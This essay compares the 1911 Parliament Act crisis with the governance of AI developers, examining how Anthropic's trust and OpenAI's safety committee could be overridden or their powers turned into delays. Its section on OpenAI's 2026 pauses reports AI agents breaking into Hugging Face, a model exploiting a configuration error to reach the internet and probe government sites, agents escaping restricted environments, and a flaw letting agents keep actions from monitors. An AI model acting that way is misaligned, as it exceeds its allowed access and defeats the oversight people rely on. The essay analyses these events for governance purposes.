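The government came closer to failure than it probably knew. The king's two private secretaries disagreed about whether he should promise to create new peers. Bercow repeats an account by the historian Robert Rhodes James that the secretary who favoured the promise lied to the king, telling him that Balfour would not take office if Asquith resigned. If this is right, George believed he had no alternative government. Had he known otherwise, he might have refused, and Asquith would have had nothing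 to threaten the Lords with.

Secrecy about the king's promise kept him out of the election campaign, but it also meant that the promise could not deter the peers. For months many Unionists thought that the talk of new peers was a bluff, or that the king would refuse to create them. In the summer of 1911 they amended the Parliament Bill so that home rule and other major changes would first need a referendum. On 20 July Asquith wrote to Balfour that the king would act on advice to create peers. When Asquith tried to explain this to the Commons four days later, Unionist members shouted him down.

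### The choice facing the peers

From then on, the Lords had to choose first whether to yield or refuse. If they refused, the government could either create new peers with the king's help or give up.

| What happens | What the Lords keep | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| The Lords yield | Their Unionist majority, and the power to delay most bills for about two years | The bill, without new peers |
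| The Lords refuse and the government creates peers | Neither their veto nor their majority | The bill and a friendly House, but also ridicule and an unhappy king |
| The Lords refuse and the government gives up | Their veto and their majority | Nothing, and it probably falls |

The Lords would lose their veto if they yielded, and both their veto and their Unionist majority if they refused and the government did not give up. The majority was still worth keeping, because a Unionist House could use the new delaying power against home rule and a Liberal House would not.

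The peers' decision therefore depended on how likely they thought a creation was. Suppose they valued the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0, and yielding at some *v* in between. If they put the probability of a creation at *p*, refusing was worth 1 − *p* on average, so they should have refused only if 1 − *p* was greater than *v*. A peer who valued yielding at 0.4, for example, should have refused only if he thought the chance of a creation was below 60%.

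Peers could therefore have two reasons for refusing. Some believed the government was bluffing (a low *p*). Others expected the new peers to come but thought a House without a veto was hardly worth saving (a low *v*). Lord Selborne, who held the second view, asked whether the House should perish in the dark by its own hand or in the light at the hands of its enemies. A clear statement from the king might change the minds of peers who suspected a bluff, but it would not change Selborne's.

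By August there were good reasons to believe the threat. The king had given his word, and if he broke it, ministers would resign and fight an election in which the monarchy would be an issue. The government could not easily back down, because the Irish Party would then have no reason to keep it in office. Asquith also had a draft list of about 250 possible peers, though he does not seem to have asked most of them. It included the novelist Thomas Hardy, the playwright J. M. Barrie and the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

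The list was too short to overcome a full Unionist turnout. In November 1909, 75 peers had voted with the government and 350 against, so another 250 would have raised the government's vote only to 325. The list would have sufficed if many Unionists stayed away. Because it was so short, the peers who wanted to fight could hope that the king might create just enough peers to pass this one bill, and that the Unionists could still have a majority afterwards.

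Carrying out the threat would also have hurt the government. Creating hundreds of peers at once would have made ministers look ridiculous and drawn the king further into party politics. A later Unionist government could have replied by creating peers of its own. And because peerages were hereditary, the Liberals could not be sure their new peers' sons would vote as their fathers had. But a Liberal majority in the Lords could have passed home rule without a two-year delay, so some of the government's supporters would have been pleased if the peers had refused.

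### The vote of 10 August 1911

The Unionist peers split into "hedgers", who would rather accept the bill than see hundreds of new Liberal peers created, and "ditchers", who would fight it to the last ditch. Lansdowne advised his followers to abstain. Curzon, who had argued for rejecting the budget, now wanted the House to yield. Lord Halsbury, a former Lord Chancellor aged 87, led the ditchers.

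Abstaining appealed to the hedgers because they could let the bill through without voting for it. But if all of them had abstained, the bill would have failed by 114 votes to 94, with only 81 Liberals and 13 bishops in favour. It passed because 37 Unionists voted for it, although they disliked it.

On the first day of the final debate, Crewe spoke of the king's reluctance, which encouraged the peers who still suspected a bluff. On the second day Lord Morley, a Liberal minister, read out a statement, approved by the king, that if the bill failed he would create enough peers to protect it against any possible combination of its opponents. This answered the doubt about whether the king would act and ruled out his creating so few peers that the Unionists would remain in control.

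The Lords then voted by 131 to 114 not to insist on their amendments. (*Two Houses go to war* (Evans, 2024) calls this the third reading, but that stage had taken place in July.) If nine of the 131 had voted the other way, the government would have lost by 123 to 122. It would also have lost if 18 of the more than 300 peers who stayed away had voted against it.

The narrow margin, however, may overstate how close the veto came to surviving. Some of the 37 Unionists probably voted for the bill only because they expected a close result, and more might have joined them if the ditchers had looked stronger. If the bill had been defeated and the king had kept his word, he would have created several hundred new peers, and much the same Act would have passed a few weeks later.

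### Who appoints whom at an AI developer

A few appointments can change the majority on a company's board, and directors, unlike peers, can lose their seats. Someone who controls appointments at an AI developer could therefore override a safety body much more easily than Asquith could override the Lords.

| Position | Who chooses the holder | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company | Shareholders have no ordinary vote on this, but terms last only a year |
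| Four of Anthropic's seven directors | The trust, through its Class T share | The trust |
| The other three Anthropic directors | Shareholders, with the founders normally deciding through Class F | Shareholders, with the same majority |
| Director of OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation |
| Member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board |

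Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones, and they must consult the company first, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

Trustees serve one-year terms, so the trust's membership can change quickly. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, followed in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Lichtenberg reports that in late October the fifth seat was empty and the other two trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. Half the trustees had therefore served less than six months, and only Shah remained from the original five.

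When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic described it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's share-sale filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

Popular AI warns against adding the founders' 50.1% of votes, which come from Class F shares, to the trust's majority of the board seats, because the two powers apply to different decisions. The founders' percentage does not fall when the company issues more Class A shares. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the founders use their controlling vote.

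Class F lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. After that, according to KSL, the board will divide into three similar-sized groups serving three-year terms. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win elections over several years to replace the whole board. It would probably also slow public shareholders who wanted directors more eager to release models.

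The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. While Class F lasts, investors who lose patience can replace a director only if the founders agree.

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can also vote shares held by charities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts published with the filing include two irrevocable proxies giving him this power. These votes hardly matter unless the founders deadlock and the Class A votes decide how Class F is used. The charities' shares could then affect the result, assuming they are Class A.

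### If Anthropic's trust refuses

Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model mainly on the ground that rivals' models are just as dangerous, and the trustees refuse to approve the Risk Report. The founders could not vote the trustees out, and waiting for their terms to expire would not help, because the trustees themselves would fill the seats. The company would have to persuade a majority of the trustees to elect more obliging colleagues, and a majority willing to do that could approve the report instead.

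The company might still influence the trust's membership, since the trustees must consult it about candidates, but too slowly to affect a model due for release next month. To override the trust quickly, the founders would need to change either the policy that requires its approval or the trust itself. The rules for changing the trust are now public, because the trust agreement is among the exhibits that Rijo lists.

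Suppose the board refuses because the four directors chosen by the trust outvote the other three. The founders already control those three seats and cannot remove any of the four directors. They would also struggle to copy Queen Anne by adding seats. According to Anthropic's filing, the directors elected through Class T make up a majority of the authorised board, so a larger board should have more of them.

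The trustees could remove the directors they chose, presumably within days. The power at Anthropic most like the creation of peers therefore belongs to the trustees, who are the safety body and could use it to enforce a refusal. If one of these directors wanted to approve a dangerous release, the trustees could threaten to replace the director before the vote.

The trust may need much longer to replace a director than to dismiss one, which weakens this threat. Jay Kreps left one of the trust's board seats in May 2026, and loops found it still empty in early October. If the chief executive can still break ties, dismissing a director without a successor ready could lose the trustees the vote they wanted to win. For one of the four seats, they might also have to win over the employees. The trustees could reduce the problem by drawing up a list of names in advance, as Asquith did, though they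 would be wise to ask the people on it whether they would serve.

### If OpenAI's committee refuses

OpenAI's committee is much easier to change, because most of the Foundation directors who choose its members are also directors of OpenAI Group. The equivalent in 1911 would have been ministers creating peers without asking the king.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, and Paul Christiano are the exceptions. They attend the company's board meetings as observers, so they can hear the case for releasing a model without voting on it. Kolter is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Christiano was one of Anthropic's first five trustees. The terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in 2025 gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. Christiano was appointed in September 2026, just before that deadline.

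Kolter and Christiano may not have enough votes between them to refuse a release. The committee's other members in 2025 were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, all of whom were also company directors. If those three still serve and Christiano has joined them, the committee has five members, and he and Kolter would need at least one company director's vote.

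Suppose they get it, and the committee refuses a flagship model by three votes to two. If nobody else has joined or left since 2025, the Foundation's board has nine members, seven of whom also direct OpenAI Group. Five votes would be enough to change the committee's membership. The majority would not need the support of Kolter, Christiano or any shareholder, and it could act at a single meeting. In November 2023, four directors dismissed Altman in a day. A reconstituted committee could approve the model at its first meeting, so the override might take less than a week.

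The process might be slowed by the rule that the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, so if the majority removed Kolter, it would have to promote Christiano or recruit somebody new. The Foundation could recruit quickly if it had a candidate waiting.

The California memorandum protects the committee less against having its members replaced than against being abolished. The duty to notify the attorney general covers material changes to the committee's authority, and a change of members does not obviously count. The attorney general could argue that replacing members to reverse their decision makes the promised power meaningless. OpenAI could answer that the committee still has every power it had before, which would be literally true, as it would have been of the Lords after a mass creation of peers.

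The law professor Jesse Fried, speaking to Fortune (2026), compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. Unilever's 2000 contract to buy the company provided for an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In December 2025 Ben & Jerry's new parent company, Magnum, introduced rules for that board, including a nine-year limit on membership. The rules excluded the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving members, so Magnum could remove the people it was in dispute with without abolishing the board. Mittal called it a power grab.

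OpenAI's directors would face some of the consequences that worried Asquith. Kolter and Christiano could resign in public, as most of Axon's ethics board did. Staff who trusted them might object, and California might sue. The directors would also have trouble presenting the new committee's approval as independent. These consequences would be most serious if the old committee had published its reasons for refusing, and fairly minor if outsiders never learned that it had refused.

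A committee member who expected to lose the vote anyway would face much the same choice as the hedgers, and could give way over this model to keep a seat from which to stop a worse one later. That reasoning made some sense for the Lords, who could still delay bills and hope that a later Parliament would repeal them. It is riskier with AI models, because a release may do irreversible damage and because members can make the same argument next time. If they give way whenever they expect the board to replace them, the board will never have to replace anyone, and the company's records will show only approvals.

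## Turning a veto into a delay: the Parliament Act and changes to company rules

The Unionist peers gave way in August 1911, and so kept their majority and the power to delay a bill for a fixed time, after which it could pass without their consent. Later governments tested that power, and one of them halved the delay. AI developers can also rewrite the rules that protect their safety bodies, often much more easily.

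### Section 2 of the Act

Section 2 covered most public bills other than money bills. In its original form, it let a bill become law without the Lords' agreement on these conditions:

1. The Commons passed the bill in three successive sessions. (A session usually lasts about a year, and an election could fall between two of them.)
2. Each time, the Commons sent it to the Lords at least a month before the session ended.
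3. The Lords rejected it each time. Failing to pass it counted as rejection, and so did insisting on amendments that the Commons would not accept.
4. At least two years separated the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session, which is the main debate on its principles, from the day the Commons passed it in the third.

After the third rejection, the bill went to the Crown for assent unless the Commons decided otherwise. The peers could not stop it by ignoring it. They also did not get a full two years to delay it, because the two-year period began at the bill's second reading in the Commons, before it reached them.

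The Commons had to pass the same bill each time. The Speaker could allow changes made necessary by the passage of time, such as new dates, and changes the Lords had made in the previous session. The Commons could suggest other amendments, but these went into the bill only if the Lords agreed. The same-bill requirement stopped ministers from waiting out the delay on one bill and then passing a different one. It also meant that a government that found a fault in its bill in the second year had to get the Lords to agree to a correction, accept the fault or start again.

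The Lords kept an absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, the maximum set by the Act in place of seven. Without this exception, a Commons majority could have postponed the next election for as long as it liked. Parliament did extend its own life in both world wars, with the Lords' agreement. The Act's limits on the veto also did not cover bills that started in the Lords or the detailed rules that ministers make under existing Acts.

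Ministers presented these changes as temporary. The Act's preamble, as UK Parliament records it, stated an intention to replace the Lords with a chamber "constituted on a popular instead of hereditary basis", but said this could not be done immediately. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had asked for those words. Prime ministers began appointing peers for life in 1958, and Parliament removed most of the hereditary ones in 1999, but voters still elect none of the members. The promise had no deadline, and nobody had a duty to carry it out. A safety body that accepts weaker powers because the company promises a better arrangement later should expect the weaker powers to last.

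### Home rule, 1912–14

The government used the procedure almost at once. The Commons gave the Irish home rule bill its second reading on 9 May 1912. The Lords rejected it by 326 votes to 69 in January 1913 and rejected it again that July. The Commons passed it for the third time on 25 May 1914, two years and 16 days after that second reading. It became law on 18 September 1914, the same day as an Act to end the Anglican Church's official status in Wales.

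By then the delay had changed the dispute. Most Protestants in Ulster, in the north of Ireland, opposed home rule, and in September 1912 more than 200,000 men there signed a pledge to resist it. They formed a private army in January 1913, and in April 1914 its organisers smuggled in about 25,000 rifles. The government began looking for ways to leave part of Ulster out of home rule. Parliament suspended the new Act when the First World War began, and in 1920 replaced it with one that divided Ireland, so home rule never took effect in the form the Commons had passed three times.

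Ulster's unionists had started organising before the Home Rule bill appeared, partly because they knew the Lords could no longer protect them, but the delay gave them time to arm. The peers could not stop the bill, but other opponents used the two years to make it unworkable. A hold on an AI model would also give people outside the formal procedure time to act. Staff might raise new concerns or a regulator might intervene, but investors and executives could use the same weeks to organise against the safety body.

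### The 1949 Act and the *Jackson* case

The Labour government elected in 1945 planned to nationalise the steel industry and expected the Lords to resist. Parliaments lasted at most five years, so a two-year delay could kill almost any controversial bill introduced in the second half of one. In 1947 ministers therefore introduced a bill to cut the requirement from three sessions and two years to two sessions and one year. The Lords refused to pass it, so the government used the 1911 procedure to pass it without them. The government held a special session of a few weeks in the autumn of 1948, mainly to fit in the required three sessions in time. The bill became law as the Parliament Act 1949 in December 1949.

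The peers had lost half of their delaying power through the same procedure that gave it to them. The 1911 Act barred using that procedure to extend the maximum length of a Parliament, but it did not bar using it to shorten the delay.

Supporters of hunting challenged this more than fifty years later, after Parliament banned hunting with dogs in 2004 under the shorter timetable. In *R (Jackson) v Attorney General*, they argued that the 1911 Act had only delegated a limited power to the Commons and the Crown, and that a body with delegated power cannot enlarge it. That would make both the 1949 Act and the Hunting Act invalid. The Court of Appeal accepted part of this argument, holding that the 1911 Act's procedure could make modest constitutional changes but not fundamental ones. In October 2005 nine Law Lords, then Britain's highest judges, unanimously rejected the challenge. They held that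 the 1911 Act had created a second way to make full Acts of Parliament, and that the 1949 Act was such an Act.

This left open whether the Commons could use the procedure to repeal the exception for prolonging a Parliament, and then use it again to postpone an election. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought it could, but most of the others who discussed the question thought it could not, because the exception would then protect nothing. None of them had to decide the question, so their remarks do not bind later courts.

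Parliament has passed seven Acts without the Lords' consent under this procedure:

| Act | What it did |
|---|---|
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Anglican Church's official status in Wales |
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Provided for home rule, but never took effect |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Cut the Lords' delay from two years to one |
| War Crimes Act 1991 | Let British courts try residents for war crimes in German-held territory |
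| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduced voting by party list for the European Parliament |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Lowered the age of consent for gay men to 16 in most of Britain |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales |

For a body in the Lords' position, the most important rule may therefore be the one that governs changes to the rules. If a company's safety body swapped its veto over releases for a 90-day delay, it should keep a veto over any change to the length of the delay, and over any change to that remaining veto. Otherwise the directors could wait 90 days once, then reduce the delay to a week for later releases.

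### Assisted dying in 2026

A bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get medical help to end their lives nearly tested the procedure again. The Commons passed it in June 2025 by 314 votes to 291. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* that it ran out of time in the Lords after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments, and that opponents of the delay accused them of talking it out. Under the Parliament Acts, the Lords' failure to pass the bill would have counted as a rejection, even though they never voted it down.

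Some supporters had talked of using the Acts to get round the Lords. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, took up the assisted dying bill in June 2026 and urged peers "not to block" it, as Morning Star's *Labour MP launches new bid to legalise assisted dying* (2026) reported. More than a year had passed since the original second reading. If the Commons had passed the same text again in time, the Lords could have delayed it only until the end of the session.

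On 11 September, however, MPs rejected the new bill (PoliticsHome's *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill* (2026)). The vote was 286 to 270, according to *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026) by Right to Life UK, a campaign group that opposed the bill. The Commons had gone from a majority of 23 in favour to a majority of 16 against, with nearly the same members. The Parliament Act was therefore not used, and the Hunting Act is still the latest law passed under it.

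It is hard to say how much of that change the peers caused. The long public argument may have persuaded members, or they may have had doubts from the start about how Parliament was handling the bill. It was a private member's bill, which the government did not sponsor, and the Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* (2026) argued that the subject deserved better than that system. But the bill would probably have become law if the Lords had passed it in 2025. The Lords' power was supposed to delay the bill by a year, but the delay defeated it because the Commons majority for it did not last that long.

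### How much influence the Lords kept

Only seven Acts have been passed in over a century under the procedure for bills other than money bills, which the Hansard Society describes as rarely used. This rarity alone proves little, because the Lords might have stopped resisting, or governments might have bargained with them to avoid the wait.

Two nationalisation bills provide good evidence that governments bargained with the Lords. The Lords agreed to the steel bill that had prompted the 1949 Act after ministers postponed the takeover until after the next election. In 1977 another Labour government got its bill to nationalise aircraft and shipbuilding firms through the Lords only after it dropped ship repairing. Both governments had the votes to insist but were short of time.

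Since 1945 the peers have generally let through bills that the governing party promised in its manifesto, a practice known as the Salisbury convention. The lack of conflict is therefore partly due to the peers' reluctance to fight elected governments, and to that extent it is not evidence of how strong the delaying power is.

The power to delay bills seems to have kept the Lords influential. It had little effect on a united majority with several years left in office, but much more when an election was approaching, as with steel, or when support within the majority was weak, as with assisted dying. If the same holds at a company, even a short delay could give a safety body considerable bargaining power, because an AI developer with a new model is nearly always short of time. It would help most when the directors were unsure about the release.

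### Amending Anthropic's trust

Anthropic explained in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it set up its trust because the law on public benefit corporations lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Whoever can amend the trust can therefore remove that accountability. The 2023 account from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance sets out three routes:

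- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders, meaning some share of the votes well above half, could act without the trustees.

The trust now has that power, so the route through the directors should have closed. The other route, through shareholders alone, allows an override. The Harvard account calls this route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees, and adds that the required supermajority grows over time because the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful. By contrast, the protection in *Jackson* and the 1949 Act shrank.

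The 2023 account gives no percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this route as a reason to doubt that the trust has any real power.

The size of the threshold matters because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. It is not obvious that an amendment to the trust would be such a matter. If it were, the founders would start with 50.1 points and would need only the following part of everyone else's votes:

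| Supermajority required | Part of the other 49.9% the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| Three-quarters | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The founders also own ordinary shares, so they would need to persuade even fewer outsiders than this. A two-thirds rule would protect the trust from public investors but hardly at all from the founders. Under an 85% rule, large investors could probably block the change, though they might be reluctant to defend a body that was delaying a profitable model. If the founders' special share did not count, the same percentages would protect the trust much better.

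A shareholder vote also takes time to arrange, but the trustees could not rely on that delay. Under the 1911 Act, the Commons had to vote again after the argument had cooled. A company could add the same safeguard by requiring two votes on any amendment, several months apart.

### Rewriting Anthropic's safety policy

Company policies are easier to change. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safety measures ready for them. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one, to delay only in the two situations described earlier, which depend partly on what its competitors are doing. It now lists separately the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

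Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while rivals pressed ahead would not help anyone. The company also argued that tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had not produced the rules it had hoped for.

Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Other critics objected that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as keeping it was becoming expensive.

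Kaplan's argument has some force, because if one careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful may end up in the lead. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable only if the company would keep it under pressure. The new policy has also made Anthropic's position more consistent. Mowshowitz concluded from the share-sale filing in October that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but would slow its development only if the whole industry did.

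The board could make this change with a single vote after consulting the trust, and it did not have to wait. The people who want to weaken a safety rule will often be the people it is about to restrict, so a fixed delay may be more useful for changes to the rules than for releases. For example, Anthropic could require that any change weakening its policy take effect six months after publication. This would cause little difficulty in ordinary times and would be a serious obstacle only when the company wanted to change the rule to release a particular model, which is when the delay would be needed.

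### The pauses at OpenAI

By its own account, OpenAI stopped some of its work at least twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company halted research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. On 7 August it decided that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which committed the company to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune described the pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns.

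OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. During the pause, staff strengthened the research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended their monitoring. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point.

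OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its post and did not say who ordered or ended the pause, or mention the Safety and Security Committee. Management probably made both decisions, in which case the company restrained itself and no one used a safety veto. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework that had required it to slow down. Most of the changes it described were stricter, but a company that can revise its rules during a pause can also change the conditions for ending it.

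Outsiders had trouble judging the pause. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that some people online asked what evidence would show that the company had finished the safety work, while others suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The timing makes marketing an unlikely motive because, according to Liu, investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's revenue, which was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. Altman said that a new model would still appear soon but that the pause would affect later releases.

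The company paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again in future, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days, which would put its start around 20 September. KQED's report dates the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause about six days long. The company may have announced the pause some days after it started.

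Before restarting training, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that the agents found flaws, which staff then fixed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

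OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, announcing on 28 September that it would not come out as planned. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont describes a delay, but the Otago Daily Times headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), describes a cancellation. The difference may not have mattered much to customers, because they had GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

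These pauses ended when the company judged that it had met its own conditions, whereas the Lords' delay ended on a set date, whatever the peers thought of the bill. Conditions are better suited to a technical danger, which does not go away just because a year has passed. But someone independent must judge whether the conditions have been met, and at OpenAI the people waiting to resume seem to have made that decision themselves.

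One of OpenAI's new rules deals with part of this problem on a small scale. When its monitoring detects that an AI agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so nobody has to prove that the alarm is real to get a pause.

Anthropic, by contrast, told Axios in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Axios noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

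### A hold on one model

The length of a delay means something very different in AI than it did in Parliament. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 gives a rough idea of the pace of AI progress. It puts a model into unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The average gain over those eight months was almost nine percentage points a month, although the progress probably came in jumps.

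Suppose a company finished a leading model in late March 2026 and its safety body imposed a hold. The table estimates the cost of the hold using Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. For illustration, it assumes that the new model would have raised revenue by 20%.

| Hold | Release date | Revenue lost | Likely position on release |
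|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Late April 2026 | $1.1 billion | Still among the leading models |
| 90 days | Late June 2026 | $3.3 billion | Probably behind at least one rival |
| One year | Late March 2027 | $13 billion | Far behind models released the previous autumn |
| Two years | Late March 2028 | $27 billion | Of little commercial use |

These sums could be too low, because revenue was growing fast. If it had kept growing by 45% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, a one-year hold starting in October would have cost about $37 billion on the same assumption. The sums could also be too high, because the company would normally have replaced the model within months and would lose the later revenue only if the hold also covered the replacements.

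That choice about scope matters more than the exact sums. A one-year hold on a single model effectively vetoes that model, since hardly anyone would want it by the time it came out, but the company could move on to the next. A one-year hold on every model of similar or greater ability would take the company out of the competition. Parliament gave the Lords a power of delay in 1911 as a weaker substitute for a veto, but for an AI developer this broader delay would be far harsher than a veto on one release.

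A hold of one to three months would be a real delay, but recent experience suggests a large developer could survive it. OpenAI paused twice and held back a model between August and October, yet it still had the top reported score on ARC-AGI-3's adapted setup in November. Anthropic had what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch in the third quarter, when its models compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use. Its growth slowed, but revenue still rose by 45%. Both companies kept selling strong models throughout, so neither case is a clean test. A 90-day hold would be much more dangerous for a smaller developer with one product and little cash.

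A short hold is worth imposing only if something useful happens during it. OpenAI strengthened its research systems during pauses of two weeks or less, and the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports have 30 days to comment, so a month is long enough for some kinds of work. A month may be far too short to correct a model that deceives its users or to understand why it does. If the danger remains when the hold expires, a body with only a delaying power cannot stop the release. It might ask to renew the hold, but unlimited renewals would amount to a veto. The Commons would have gained little in 1911 if the Lords could have restarted the two-year delay whenever they wished.

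Developers also keep training a model while they wait, which raises the problem that the Act solved by requiring the Commons to pass the same bill each time. If the company could change the model freely, it could wait out the hold with a modest model and then release a much more powerful one. But restarting the clock after every change would give staff a reason to leave faults alone. The Speaker's two exceptions would work quite well here. Without restarting the clock, the company could make changes that the passage of time required, such as security updates, and changes that the safety body had asked for. Anything that added a new ability would count as a new model and begin a new hold.

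## Where the comparison fails

The lesson most people take from 1911, that an elected house should prevail over an unelected one, does not apply to an AI developer. The Lords also differ from a safety body in other ways, some of which weaken the precedent much more than others.

### Authority

The Liberals could say that voters had chosen the Commons majority and could remove it. A board that overrode a safety body could claim to speak for shareholders, founders, a trust or a stated mission, but not for the people a dangerous model might harm.

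Sam Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. A general question like this does not show how people would judge a refusal that kept a useful model from them, but the result gives a board little basis for claiming that the public supports overriding one.

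The best reply is that a safety body has no mandate either. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Lloyd George questioned the power of 500 men chosen accidentally, and a critic could question the power of a trust with at most five members in the same way.

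This reply is correct, but it doesn't give the board a mandate. The democratic argument supports neither side, so the dispute has to be settled by asking who understands the danger better and who has more to gain from ignoring it. Defenders of unelected chambers usually make arguments of this kind. Those arguments were weak in 1911 because voters had chosen the other house, but they deserve more weight in a company, where the public hasn't elected anyone.

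### Parliamentary sovereignty

McLean argues that the crisis destroyed the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty. In the standard account of 1911, by contrast, the constitution worked because the Lords gave way to the elected house and Parliament remained the supreme law-making body.

The lawyer A. V. Dicey gave the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty its classic form in 1885. He held that Parliament, meaning the monarch, the Lords and the Commons acting together, could make or repeal any law, and that nobody could set its laws aside. McLean objects that the three were deadlocked from 1909 to 1914. McLean and Nou write that each side could veto laws in the disputed areas, but neither could make or repeal them. The rules didn't favour the elected side either. The Liberals and their allies had to win three elections to carry out their programme, whereas the Unionists, with a friendly House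 of Lords and kings, would have needed to win only one.

When the Commons seemed about to get its way, leading Unionist lawyers abandoned the doctrine. Dicey wrote in 1913 that oppression might justify "what was technically conspiracy or rebellion". Sir William Anson told The Times that Ulster's Protestants were right to resist home rule whatever a referendum or election showed. In March 1914 about 60 cavalry officers at the Curragh, an army camp in Ireland, said they would resign rather than help guard arms depots in Ulster. The Secretary for War then promised that no soldiers would have to enforce home rule there. McLean calls this episode, together with the gun-running a month later, a coup d'état.

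That term is debatable, since the officers threatened to resign and did not try to take power. McLean's case is also stronger against parliamentary sovereignty as a description of politics than against it as a rule of law. Parliament went on passing other major Acts in these years, including the one that created national insurance, and nobody else claimed the right to make or repeal a statute. But the government had lost much of its ability to apply a law that it had the votes to pass.

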